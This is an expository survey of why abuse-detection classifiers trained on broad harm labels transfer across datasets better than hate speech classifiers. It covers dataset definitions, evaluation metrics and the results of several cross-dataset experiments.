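# Why Classifiers Trained on Broad Harm Labels Transfer Better Across Datasets Than Hate Speech Classifiers

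## Harm labels, datasets and how transfer is measured

Websites that host public discussion use text classifiers, which are programs that sort writing into categories, to find harmful posts. Developers train these classifiers on datasets of posts that people have labelled as harmful or benign. The classifiers usually do well on new posts from the same dataset and worse on posts from other datasets. Several studies have found that this drop in performance tends to be smaller for classifiers trained on a broad label, such as toxic, offensive or abusive, than for those trained on a narrow one, such as hate speech, sexism or racism.

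In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google, on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each labelled toxic or normal, and then ran it on tweets. It flagged 94% of the tweets that annotators had labelled abusive but only 26% of those labelled sexist. Both groups were tweets, so the move from Wikipedia to Twitter cannot by itself explain the gap. The low rate for sexist tweets is surprising because most people would call a sexist remark rude, and rudeness is close to what toxic means. The gap arises partly because researchers told each group of annotators to look for different things.

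### How dataset makers word the labels

The usual technical sense of "toxic" comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, a free service that scores comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Because the definition depends on the comment's probable effect on other people in the conversation, the rudeness can be about any subject and aimed at anyone. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The wording remains in the Wikipedia toxicity dataset from the example above, whose toxic class also explicitly includes hateful and aggressive comments.

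The label "offensive" is broader still in one respect, because it covers profanity that attacks nobody. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), whose annotators were asked to mark any tweet that contained profanity, an insult or a threat, whether "veiled or direct". A tweet that swears about a bad day therefore counts as offensive.

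*Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) produced the best-known version of the label abusive. Founta and colleagues began with five harmful labels (offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying) and gave crowdworkers a definition of each. Between 10 and 20 people then labeled each of 88 tweets that an earlier round had marked as inappropriate. The annotators seldom agreed on which label applied, and their votes for offensive and abusive tended to go together (a correlation of 0.32). Founta and colleagues merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one label. They dropped cyberbullying, which few people chose and which involves repetition that a single tweet cannot show. They tried all three words as the name of the merged label, got similar results, and kept abusive, which they had defined as strongly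 impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity. They kept hateful separate because votes for it did not correlate with votes for any other label. With the shorter list, at least four out of five annotators agreed on the label for almost 70% of the tweets.

Definitions of hate speech differ in detail but share the condition that the attack must concern the victim's membership of a group. Founta and colleagues name race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability and gender. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, define it as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. They exclude tweets that merely contain a slur, since people quote rap lyrics and use slurs among friends. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful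 People?*, instead used a checklist of 11 criteria, any one of which is enough. The first is the use of a sexist or racial slur. Several others have little to do with vocabulary, such as a negative stereotype of a minority, criticism of a minority without a well-founded argument, or support for a hashtag like #BanIslam.

Hate speech is usually defined as a subset of broader harm categories. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, treat offensive and abusive as umbrella terms and place hate speech under both. OLID's annotators decide whether a tweet is offensive, then whether it has a target, then whether that target is an individual, a group or something else. Zampieri and colleagues note that many of the insults aimed at groups are what people commonly call hate speech. Insults aimed at groups make up 1,152 of OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets, about a quarter.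 The version of the Wikipedia comments dataset distributed by TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, similarly has a toxicity label with five subtypes, one of which is identity attack.

The nesting of hate speech within abusive language can disappear in the data. Each tweet in the Founta and Davidson datasets gets a single label by majority vote, so a tweet labelled hateful cannot also be labelled abusive or offensive. A researcher who uses only the abusive tweets as the harmful class therefore leaves out most of the recognised hate speech.

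### Breadth of harm and breadth of target

Harm labels differ in how many kinds of harm they cover and how many groups of targets they include. The label "toxic" covers many kinds of harm, including swearing, insults, threats and hate. A label for hate speech against any group covers a narrower kind of harm but a broad range of targets, so it includes both sexism and racism. Other labels are narrow in both respects. For example, Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, built the HatEval dataset for a competition and asked annotators to mark hate speech only against women or immigrants.

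The HatEval guidelines, as reproduced in the text classification benchmark *RAFT* (2021), tell annotators not to mark hate speech against targets the dataset does not cover. A tweet that vilifies gay men therefore goes into the benign class, alongside harmless tweets. The benign class of any dataset holds whatever its label leaves out, and a narrow label leaves out a good deal of abuse, so a classifier trained on such data sees abusive examples labelled benign. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko ran into the same problem in testing. They excluded the "neither" tweets of the Waseem and Hovy dataset from their test because that class mixes harmless tweets with abusive ones that are neither racist nor sexist.

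Annotators may also apply a label more broadly or narrowly than its definition. The hate speech definition used by Davidson and colleagues does not exclude attacks on women, but their annotators tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and words that demean women as only offensive. The resulting hate speech label therefore covers a narrower range of targets than its definition.

### The main datasets

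Six datasets recur in the transfer experiments. All are in English, or have an English part, which is the part described here.

| Dataset | Platform | How collected | Labels | Size | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia toxicity dataset | Wikipedia discussion pages | Random comments, plus comments by users blocked for personal attacks | Toxic, normal | about 160,000 | 10% |
| Founta dataset | Twitter | 87.5% random; 12.5% chosen for negative sentiment and an offensive word | Abusive, hateful, spam, normal | 80,000 | 37% (without spam) |
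| Davidson dataset | Twitter | Tweets containing terms from a hate speech lexicon | Hate speech, offensive, neither | 24,802 | 5% (hate speech) or 81% (hate speech and offensive) |
| Waseem and Hovy dataset | Twitter | Searches for slurs, contentious terms and prolific users | Racist, sexist, neither | 16,914 | 32% |
| OLID | Twitter | Keyword searches, half of them political | Offensive, not offensive; then type and target | 14,100 | 33% |
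| HatEval | Twitter | Accounts of likely victims, histories of known haters, keywords | Hateful towards women or immigrants, or not | 13,000 | 42% |

The Founta figure needs caution because the counts behind it add up to more than the 80,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues describe. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko give those counts as 32,115 abusive or hateful tweets and 53,851 normal ones. In the original account, the two harmful labels drew a little under 20% of all the annotators' votes, counting those for spam.

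The last column is a poor guide to how common abuse is online, because the collectors largely determined its values. In the random part of their sample, Founta and colleagues found that only about 4% of the annotations were abusive or hateful. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) labelled the comments that the Wikipedia toxicity dataset extends, and found personal attacks in 0.9% of random comments and 16.9% of comments by blocked users. About 10% of the tweets that Basile and colleagues first annotated were hateful, and they raised the share to 42% in the released data by over-representing those tweets. Zampieri and colleagues picked their keywords to keep offensive tweets at around 30%. Waseem and Hovy did not rebalance their data, because they wanted it to be realistic, but they had found the tweets by searching for slurs and contentious topics.

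### The cross-dataset test

To measure transfer, researchers train a classifier on one dataset (the source) and test it on another (the target) without further training. Because the datasets have different labels, they first convert every label to either harmful or benign (binarisation). Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Towards multidomain and multilingual abusive language detection*, report that researchers usually combine the different harmful labels into one class and keep only the top layer where the annotation has several, as in OLID.

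The choice of which labels count as harmful can change what a classifier learns. Annotators called 76% of the tweets in the Davidson dataset offensive but not hateful. If these tweets count as harmful, 81% of the dataset is positive and the classifier learns to spot crude language. If they count as benign, 5% is positive and the classifier has to separate hate speech from a benign class that consists mostly of crude language. Two studies can therefore report results on the Davidson dataset for nearly opposite tasks. Spam in the Founta dataset raises a smaller version of the same problem, since a researcher can drop it or add it to the benign class.

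After binarisation, the researcher trains a classifier on part of the source dataset, tests it on the held-out part and on every other dataset, then repeats this with each dataset as the source. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, did this with the Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and Founta datasets and OLID. Four datasets give a grid of 16 scores, with sources as rows and targets as columns. The four scores on the diagonal, where source and target are the same, are the results a paper about a single dataset would report. The other 12 measure transfer. The type of model should be the same throughout, or differences between models get mixed up with differences between datasets. Yin and Zubiaga point out that Gröndahl and colleagues did not control for this in their much-cited 2018 comparison.

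Each row shows how well a given source transfers to other datasets, and each column shows how hard a given target is. If every source does well on a target, the target is easy, and a high score there is weak evidence for any particular source. Comparisons within a column are safer because all the classifiers in it are tested on the same posts with the same labels. Row averages can be slightly misleading because they normally omit the diagonal, where a classifier is tested on its own source dataset. Each source is therefore averaged over a different set of targets, and the average for the dataset that is the hardest target leaves out the hardest test.

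"Performance drop" is also ambiguous, because it can be measured against the classifier's score on its source dataset or against the score of a classifier trained on the target. Suppose a classifier scores 0.90 on held-back posts from its source and 0.70 on the target, where a classifier trained on the target scores 0.75. The drop is 20 points by the first measure and 5 by the second. Most of the 20-point drop therefore comes from the difficulty of the target.

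### Reading the scores

The common metrics all come from counting the harmful and benign posts that a classifier flags and those it doesn't. Recall is the fraction of harmful posts that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the fraction of benign posts that it flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged posts that are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the benign class.

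Recall and the false positive rate each concern one class, so adding more benign posts of the same sort to a test set leaves both unchanged. Precision has no such protection. Take a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and give it 1,000 posts of which 500 are harmful. It flags 400 harmful posts and 50 benign ones, for a precision of 0.89 and a harmful-class F1 of 0.84. Now give it 1,000 posts of which 50 are harmful. It flags 40 of those and 95 of the 950 benign ones. Precision falls to 0.30 and F1 to 0.43, although the classifier treats each kind of post exactly as before. In general, with *p* for the share of positives, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

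F1 = 2*pr* / (*p*(1 + *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The following table applies this to the same imaginary classifier at shares of positives close to those of real datasets.

| Share of positives | Comparable dataset | Precision | Harmful-class F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Davidson dataset, offensive counted as harmful | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 50% | (balanced) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 33% | OLID | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
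| 10% | Wikipedia toxicity dataset | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 5% | Davidson dataset, hate speech only | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Basile and colleagues ranked the HatEval entries by macro-F1 because they wanted a measure independent of class size. Macro-F1 weights both classes equally, but the F1 of each class still changes with the share of positives. The same classifier's macro-F1 is 16 points lower on a test set with 5% harmful posts than on a balanced one. A drop of that size in a cross-dataset grid could come from poor transfer, or simply from a target dataset with few harmful posts.

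Trivial classifiers provide a baseline for transfer scores. On the OLID test set, Zampieri and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.42 for a rule that labels every tweet inoffensive, so a transferred classifier that scores 0.45 there is barely better than that rule. A useless rule can score much higher on harmful-class F1. Flagging every post gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives, which gives an F1 of about 0.90 on the Davidson dataset if offensive tweets count as harmful.

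A single score also hides the balance between missed abuse and normal posts wrongly flagged. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained their classifier once on all the Wikipedia comments, with about ten normal comments for each toxic one, and once on equal numbers of each. The balanced version caught more of the abuse but wrongly flagged more normal tweets. Macro-F1 barely changed, at 0.899 for the full data and 0.896 for the balanced data. They recommend reporting results for each class separately, with the consequences of each kind of error in mind.

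Even recall is an average over all the kinds of content in the harmful class. The classifier that missed about three-quarters of the sexist tweets still had a high overall macro-F1 of 0.90 on the same test. The test set held 27,150 abusive tweets and 3,430 sexist ones, so good results on the abusive tweets largely hid the failures on the sexist ones.

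## What the cross-dataset experiments found

Since 2018, several research groups have run train-test grids of this kind, with classifiers ranging from linear models that weigh individual words to BERT and its close relatives. The absolute scores are out of date because newer models have superseded the older ones. The differences between sources tested with the same model are more useful, and they provide most of the evidence on broad and narrow labels.

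### A first grid of nine datasets

Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each of nine English datasets and tested each SVM on all nine. The SVM multiplies the count of each word in a post by a weight learned in training, and flags the post if the total is high enough. The researchers preferred it to a neural network because people can inspect the weights.

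Four of the datasets consist of Wikipedia comments, labelled respectively for aggression, personal attacks, toxicity, and any of six kinds of toxic content. Many comments appear in more than one of these datasets, so Karan and Šnajder drew no conclusions from tests within this group. The other five are newspaper readers' comments rated for toxicity, Fox News comments labelled for hate, social media posts labelled for aggression, the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and a smaller set of tweets that Waseem later labelled for racism and sexism.

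The table gives F1 scores on the harmful class for part of the grid. The last row gives the F1 of a rule that flags every post, which is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is each target's share of positives.

| Trained on | Newspaper comments | Fox News comments | Waseem and Hovy dataset | Wikipedia toxicity dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper comments (toxic) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Social media posts (aggressive) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
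| Fox News comments (hateful) | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Waseem and Hovy dataset (racist, sexist) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Wikipedia toxicity dataset (toxic) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Rule that flags every post | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Scores often fell by more than half when researchers tested a classifier on a new dataset. Having far more training data did not make up for the change. The Wikipedia toxicity classifier, trained on 95,692 comments, scored 0.16 on the Fox News comments, where a classifier trained on 1,069 Fox News comments scored 0.49.

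This first grid gives little support to the idea that broad labels transfer better. The two broad sources at the top of the table appear to transfer best, but the newspaper classifier scored within 0.02 of the flag-everything rule on seven of the eight other datasets, so it probably flagged almost every post. The aggression classifier beat the rule by about 0.05 on the Wikipedia datasets and only matched it on the Waseem and Hovy dataset. The four Wikipedia classifiers, whose labels also cover many kinds of abuse, scored between 0.05 and 0.16 on the newspaper and Fox News comments. The grid was also not designed to test the effect of broad labels. Karan and Šnajder note that the type of abuse and the size of the dataset vary together in their design, so they observe only the joint effect.

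The grid also shows that classifiers can transfer badly between datasets that share a label. The classifier trained on Waseem's later tweets scored 0.17 on the Waseem and Hovy dataset, although annotators labeled both for racism and sexism. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy scored 0.42 on the later tweets.

The word weights suggest why a classifier trained on a narrow dataset might transfer poorly. For Waseem's later tweets, the ten most heavily weighted words included "models", "adorable" and "blondemoment", which point to particular conversations more than to abuse. Karan and Šnajder combined pairs of datasets using three copies of every word, one shared by both datasets and one for each dataset alone. When they added the aggression data, the most heavily weighted shared words were common insults, and the sexism-related words moved to the copy for Waseem's tweets. F1 on those tweets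 rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Overall, performance improved significantly on six of the nine datasets when they were paired with at least one other.

### Four Twitter datasets and one model

Swamy and colleagues removed platform as a variable by using only tweets. They first compared BERT with an SVM and two recurrent neural networks, and BERT did best on all four datasets. They then trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on the others. The macro-F1 scores are below, and the last column gives each classifier's average over the three datasets it was not trained on.

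| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy dataset | Davidson dataset | Founta dataset | OLID | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy dataset | 0.876 | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.57 |
| Davidson dataset | 0.693 | 0.935 | 0.916 | 0.685 | 0.76 |
| Founta dataset | 0.605 | 0.756 | 0.934 | 0.745 | 0.70 |
| OLID | 0.627 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.774 | 0.76 |

The classifier trained only on racism and sexism has a much lower average score than the three trained on broader harm. It also comes last on every dataset except its own, by 0.09 on OLID, 0.20 on the Davidson dataset and 0.33 on the Founta dataset. Its average excludes the dataset it was trained on, Waseem and Hovy, which is the hardest test set, so the averages, if anything, understate the gap.

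Dataset size is unlikely to explain why OLID transfers far better than the Waseem and Hovy dataset. OLID has 14,100 tweets, not many more than the 11,112 Waseem and Hovy tweets that Swamy and colleagues could still download. Performance on the training dataset is no better an explanation, because OLID's in-dataset score of 0.774 is the lowest of the four, while the Waseem and Hovy classifier scored 0.876.

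Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about labels. Twitter had removed many of the tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset by 2019, leaving only 17 of 1,972 racist tweets and 2,910 sexist ones, so the narrow source is in effect a sexism dataset. For the broad sources, Swamy and colleagues counted hateful and offensive tweets together as harmful in the Davidson dataset, and hateful and abusive tweets together in the Founta dataset. Hate speech makes up about 7% of the harmful class in Davidson and 15% in Founta. The experiment therefore compares four datasets that differ in how their makers found the tweets as well as in how broad their labels are. Swamy and colleagues attributed the differences in transfer mainly to the share of positive examples in each source.

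The Founta dataset and OLID transferred to each other especially well. A classifier trained on the Founta dataset scored only 0.03 less on OLID than one trained on OLID. Yin and Zubiaga describe a similar cluster of the Founta dataset, a set of toxic Wikipedia comments and a collection of abusive messages known as flames. In that experiment, which used fastText, a simple classifier built on word vectors, classifiers trained on any of the three datasets scored above 0.70 on the other two. Scores were about 0.60 or less when the training or test data came from outside the group. All three datasets have broad labels, and they come from different platforms.

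Swamy and colleagues also applied the OLID classifier to every tweet in the other datasets and, for each dataset, counted how many tweets of each class it classified as offensive.

| Dataset | Class | Flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Founta dataset | Abusive | 97% |
| Founta dataset | Hateful | 78% |
| Founta dataset | Normal | 9% |
| Davidson dataset | Offensive | 87% |
| Davidson dataset | Hate speech | 84% |
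| Davidson dataset | Neither | 31% |
| Waseem and Hovy dataset | Sexist | 43% |
| Waseem and Hovy dataset | Neither | 20% |

Abusive and hateful tweets in the Founta dataset were collected the same way, so the 19-point gap between them reflects a difference in content. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found the same kind of gap with their Wikipedia classifier. The two harmful classes in the Davidson dataset differ by only three points, perhaps because the dataset's makers found every tweet by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon. The classifier caught fewer than half of the sexist tweets and flagged a fifth of the tweets labelled neither racist nor sexist.

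### Nine datasets with a common set of categories

The most direct evidence on labels comes from Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), who standardised the class labels of nine public English datasets so that categories such as toxic, offensive and hate speech could be compared across them. They trained four types of model (BERT, its smaller variant ALBERT, fastText and an SVM) and tested each within its own dataset and on the others. Models trained on the toxic, abusive and offensive categories transferred better to other datasets than models trained on hate speech. According to Yin and Zubiaga, BERT and ALBERT tended to transfer best, although fastText beat BERT on some combinations of datasets.

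Fortuna and colleagues then asked which properties of a classifier predict how well it transfers. They studied 1,698 binary classifiers: 450 each of BERT, ALBERT and fastText, and 348 SVMs. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each classifier's performance from the properties of the model and its data. The properties that contribute most to good predictions are candidates for explaining transfer.

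Classifiers transferred well only if they performed well within their source dataset. Several other properties mattered as much, including the category the classifier trained on, the category it had to detect, and the percentage of vocabulary from outside the training domain. Yin and Zubiaga add that Fortuna and colleagues could not confirm an effect of class proportions, and that the size of the training data seems to matter little once other factors are controlled.

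The results of Swamy and colleagues are consistent with good performance on a classifier's own dataset being necessary for transfer, but not sufficient. Their classifier trained on sexism-heavy data did well on its own dataset and badly on all the others.

The 1,698 classifiers all come from nine datasets, so they are not 1,698 independent pieces of evidence about labels. A category that occurs in only a few of those datasets is confounded with their platforms, search terms and annotators. If makers of toxicity datasets tend to sample widely and makers of hate speech datasets tend to search for slurs, category can predict transfer in a random forest even when sampling is partly responsible. The vocabulary finding has the same problem, because the words in a source depend on its topics as well as its label. The study still establishes that the advantage of broad categories appears over more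 datasets and more types of model than any single grid contains, and that category remains informative alongside the other properties.

### Breadth of target

Pamungkas and Patti (2019), in *Cross-domain and Cross-lingual Abusive Language Detection*, tested their hypothesis that training on a dataset with broad coverage and testing on a narrower one would work better than the reverse. They used four Twitter datasets: OLID as the most general, HatEval, the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and a dataset of harassing tweets that include racism, misogyny, profanity and threats. They ran each pairing with a linear classifier and a small recurrent network, both with and without HurtLex, a multilingual lexicon of hateful words in 17 categories.

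These are the harmful-class F1 scores for the recurrent network with the lexicon. The last row again shows the scores for the flag-everything rule, assuming each test set has the same share of positives as the full dataset it comes from.

| Trained on | Harassment dataset | Waseem and Hovy dataset | HatEval | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment dataset | 0.418 | 0.229 | 0.446 | 0.249 |
| Waseem and Hovy dataset | 0.373 | 0.749 | 0.546 | 0.244 |
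| HatEval | 0.354 | 0.374 | 0.604 | 0.436 |
| OLID | 0.404 | 0.415 | 0.554 | 0.598 |
| Rule that flags every post | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

OLID was the best outside training source for each of the other three datasets, and this held in 11 of the 12 comparisons across the four model versions. The exception was HatEval with the recurrent network and no lexicon, where training on the Waseem and Hovy dataset gave a higher score (0.548 against 0.516). Each transfer from OLID to a narrower dataset also scored higher than the reverse transfer, as the hypothesis predicts.

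The size of that asymmetry depends on the measure. A classifier trained on OLID scores 0.05 lower on HatEval than one trained on HatEval, while a classifier trained on HatEval scores 0.16 lower on OLID than one trained on OLID. Between OLID and the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the drops are nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.35. Much of the difference between 0.415 and 0.244 therefore arises because OLID is harder even for a classifier trained on it.

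None of the transferred classifiers beats the rule that flags every post. A broad source can look better on this metric simply by flagging more posts. For example, when tested on the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the linear classifier without the lexicon had a recall of 0.39 and a precision of 0.46 when trained on OLID, compared with a recall of 0.11 and a precision of 0.62 when trained on HatEval. Training on OLID led the classifier to catch more of the harmful tweets, but a larger share of the tweets it flagged were false alarms. That tradeoff might suit a moderation team that reviews every flagged post, but might not suit a site that deletes flagged posts automatically.

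The harassment dataset does not fit the hypothesis well. Its label covers several kinds of abuse, yet it was the weakest training source overall, and classifiers trained on it scored poorly even on its own test set. Pamungkas and Patti attribute this to the small set of keywords used to collect its tweets. The broad label did not help when the tweets came from such a narrow search.

In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) studied breadth of target separately from breadth of harm. They removed the offensive tweets from the Davidson dataset and the abusive ones from the Founta dataset, leaving only hate speech and benign tweets. They treated these two as generic hate datasets, whose hate can concern any group, and compared them with datasets about a single topic. Two of the single-topic datasets were misogyny collections from 2018 competitions. The others came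 from HatEval and the Waseem and Hovy dataset, each of which they split into a part about women and a part about race or immigrants. They also combined the topic-specific datasets into a gender mixture and a race mixture.

They trained five models on each source: RoBERTa (a refined BERT), T5 (a model that gives its answers as text) and three BERT-type models that other researchers had already adapted to abusive language. The table shows the range of macro-F1 scores across the five models.

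| Target | Trained on the target | Trained on generic hate | Trained on the gender mixture | Trained on the race mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy dataset, sexism | 0.86–0.87 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.44–0.45 |
| Waseem and Hovy dataset, racism | 0.86–0.88 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Davidson dataset, hate | 0.92–0.94 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.48–0.62 |
| Founta dataset, hate | 0.79–0.86 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.54–0.61 |

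For the two generic targets, the generic source is the other generic dataset. For the sexism and racism targets, the range covers each generic dataset and the two combined. The gender mixture includes the sexism part of the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and the race mixture includes the racism part, so their high scores on those targets are not tests of transfer.

Classifiers trained on one topic were close to useless on the other. Labelling every tweet benign would give a macro-F1 of about 0.44 on the sexism target and 0.46 on the racism target. Classifiers trained on the race mixture did no better than this baseline on sexism, and those trained on the gender mixture barely beat it on racism. The topic mixtures also transferred poorly to the generic datasets. Combining both topics helped, but macro-F1 reached only 0.67 to 0.73 on the Davidson dataset and 0.60 to 0.63 on the Founta dataset, well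 below the scores from training on one generic dataset and testing on the other.

Classifiers trained on generic hate datasets detected racism much better than sexism, even though those datasets define hate to cover all groups. The Davidson annotators tended to label words that demean women as offensive rather than hateful. This would explain part of the gap, since removing the offensive tweets also removes many of the examples that would have taught a classifier to recognize sexism.

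Training on the target dataset did not always give the best results. On HatEval's tweets about immigrants, the five models scored between 0.38 and 0.42 when trained on HatEval's own training set and between 0.57 and 0.69 when trained on the hateful and normal tweets of the Founta dataset. Bourgeade and colleagues attribute this to a shift in content between HatEval's training and test sets. Researchers who measure a drop against a target-trained classifier assume that this classifier performs best, which was not true here.

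A further test used 6,196 tweets of implicit hate, grouped by the people they attack. The T5 model trained on the Founta hate tweets flagged 82% of the tweets about Muslims, 79% of those about Black people and 47% of those about immigrants and refugees. When trained on the racism half of the Waseem and Hovy dataset, it flagged 40% of the tweets about Muslims and at most 7% for any other group, so it evidently learned to recognize racism against only one target from that dataset. When trained on the gender mixture, it flagged 33% of the 58 tweets about gender and at most 4% for any other group. All of these tweets are hateful, so the figures measure only recall, and a model that flags tweets too readily would also score well.

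A classifier trained on a broad dataset can still do poorly on a narrow one, as Gajewska (2026) found in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*. She trained two BERT-type models on 800 posts from BAN-PL, a dataset of general harmful content that moderators had removed from the Polish site Wykop.pl, and tested them on Facebook comments about a controversy involving a well-known woman.

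| Model | General harm to general harm | General harm to misogyny | Misogyny to misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | 0.830 | 0.507 | 0.760 |

The Polish BERT model scored 0.31 lower on misogyny than on its source dataset, and 0.19 lower than the same model trained on misogyny. So about 0.12 of the drop comes from the difficulty of the misogyny comments themselves. A version of HerBERT that other researchers had trained on safety data (examples of content that an AI system should refuse or filter) scored 0.686 on misogyny without any training on the new dataset. The test set has only 174 comments. Two large language models supplied most of the labels, and an expert settled their disagreements. On a sample of 100 comments, the expert agreed with the better of the two models 79% of the time. The experiment also has no source dataset with narrow labels,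 so it shows how much a model trained on broad labels loses on a narrow target, but not whether one trained on narrow labels would have lost more elsewhere.

### Labels and whole datasets

Across the experiments, a classifier's score on held-out posts from its source dataset overstates how well it does on other datasets. The narrowest sources, which cover one kind of target, are among the worst for anything outside their topic. For less narrow sources, the results depend on the experiment's design. Karan and Šnajder, Swamy and colleagues, and Pamungkas and Patti compared whole datasets, which differ in label, topic, platform and collection method all at once. Bourgeade and colleagues studied only hate speech and varied the range of targets, so their results bear on breadth of target but not breadth of harm. Yin and Zubiaga single out two studies that compared individual classes, one by Nejadgholi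 and Kiritchenko and the other by Fortuna and colleagues. More general labels transferred better in both, but only Fortuna and colleagues varied the training category over many sources.

Merging labels is still standard practice, although it blurs the comparison. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) maps sixteen datasets in four languages to two classes, hate and neutral. Where a dataset distinguished hate from offensive language, both became hate. The paper describes this as a simplification that readers should keep in mind when interpreting cross-dataset comparisons.

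Two of the earlier studies trained on the Davidson dataset with different labels, so comparing them gives a rough test of the label's effect. Swamy and colleagues merged hateful and offensive tweets, and scored 0.69 on the remainder of the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which was nearly all sexism. Bourgeade and colleagues used only hate speech as positives, and scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on the sexism half of the same dataset. The broader label scored at least 15 points higher. The gain disappears for the Founta dataset, where the merged label scored 0.60 and hate speech alone scored between 0.51 and 0.61, depending on the model.

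The two studies used different models, different numbers of training tweets and different surviving versions of the target dataset, so the 15 points are only a rough indication. But the contents of the merged classes plausibly explain the contrast. Many of the offensive tweets in the Davidson dataset demean women, which is the harm the target dataset covers. The abusive tweets in the Founta dataset were mostly labeled that way for their profanity, so adding them would teach a classifier little about sexism. If that is right, a broader label helps most when the added posts contain the kind of harm the target dataset covers.

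## How far the definitions of two labels overlap

The simplest explanation for good transfer is that the source and target labels cover mostly the same posts. A classifier trained to find swearing will do well on a dataset whose annotators marked swearing as harmful, whatever they called the label, and badly on one whose annotators were looking for stereotypes about women. On this account, broad labels transfer well because they include most of what other labels cover. Hate speech is a kind of offensive language, so a classifier that catches all offensive language also catches hate speech, while one that catches only hate speech misses most other offensive language. This reasoning holds for recall, but whether it holds for F1 depends on what else is in the test set.

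### Two perfect classifiers

Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are offensive, 60 of those 300 are also hateful, and one classifier detects offensive posts perfectly while another detects hateful posts perfectly. On hate speech, the offence classifier has a recall of 1, because its 300 flagged posts include all 60 hateful ones, and a precision of 60/300, or 0.2. On offence, the hate classifier has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so the harmful-class F1 is 0.33 in both directions.

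The equality holds for any pair of labels. If *A* is the set of posts that the source label picks out and *B* the set that the target label picks out, a perfect classifier for *A* scores

F1 = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

on *B*, and swapping *A* and *B* changes nothing. The same goes for the benign class, so macro-F1 is also equal in both directions, at 0.59 here. Nesting alone therefore cannot explain why classifiers trained on broad labels get a higher F1 elsewhere.

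An offence classifier's score on hate speech can depend on which posts make up the benign class. Its only errors here are the 240 posts that are offensive but not hateful. If the researcher removes them, leaving 60 hateful posts and 700 inoffensive ones, the classifier scores a perfect 1. If 60 of the 240 stay in, it scores 0.67.

This cleaning does not improve a narrow classifier's score. Suppose half of the 60 hateful posts are sexist and half are racist. The table compares the harmful-class F1 of a perfect sexism classifier with that of the offence classifier, first with all the non-hateful posts in the benign class and then with only the 700 inoffensive ones.

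| Classifier | Target label | F1, all other posts benign | F1, only inoffensive posts benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Hate speech | 0.33 | 1 |
| Offence | Sexism | 0.18 | 1 |
| Offence | Racism | 0.18 | 1 |
| Sexism | Offence | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Sexism | Hate speech | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sexism | Racism | 0 | 0 |

In the first column of scores, the narrow sexism classifier averages 0.28 and the broad classifier averages 0.23. In the second column, the sexism classifier still averages 0.28, but the broad classifier averages 1. The sexism classifier loses points because it misses harmful posts, so removing benign posts cannot raise its score.

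Some test sets include offensive tweets in the benign class, and others leave them out. HatEval's benign class includes them, and so does the benign class of the Davidson dataset when researchers count only hate speech as harmful. Bourgeade and colleagues removed such tweets, and Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used only normal tweets as benign examples.

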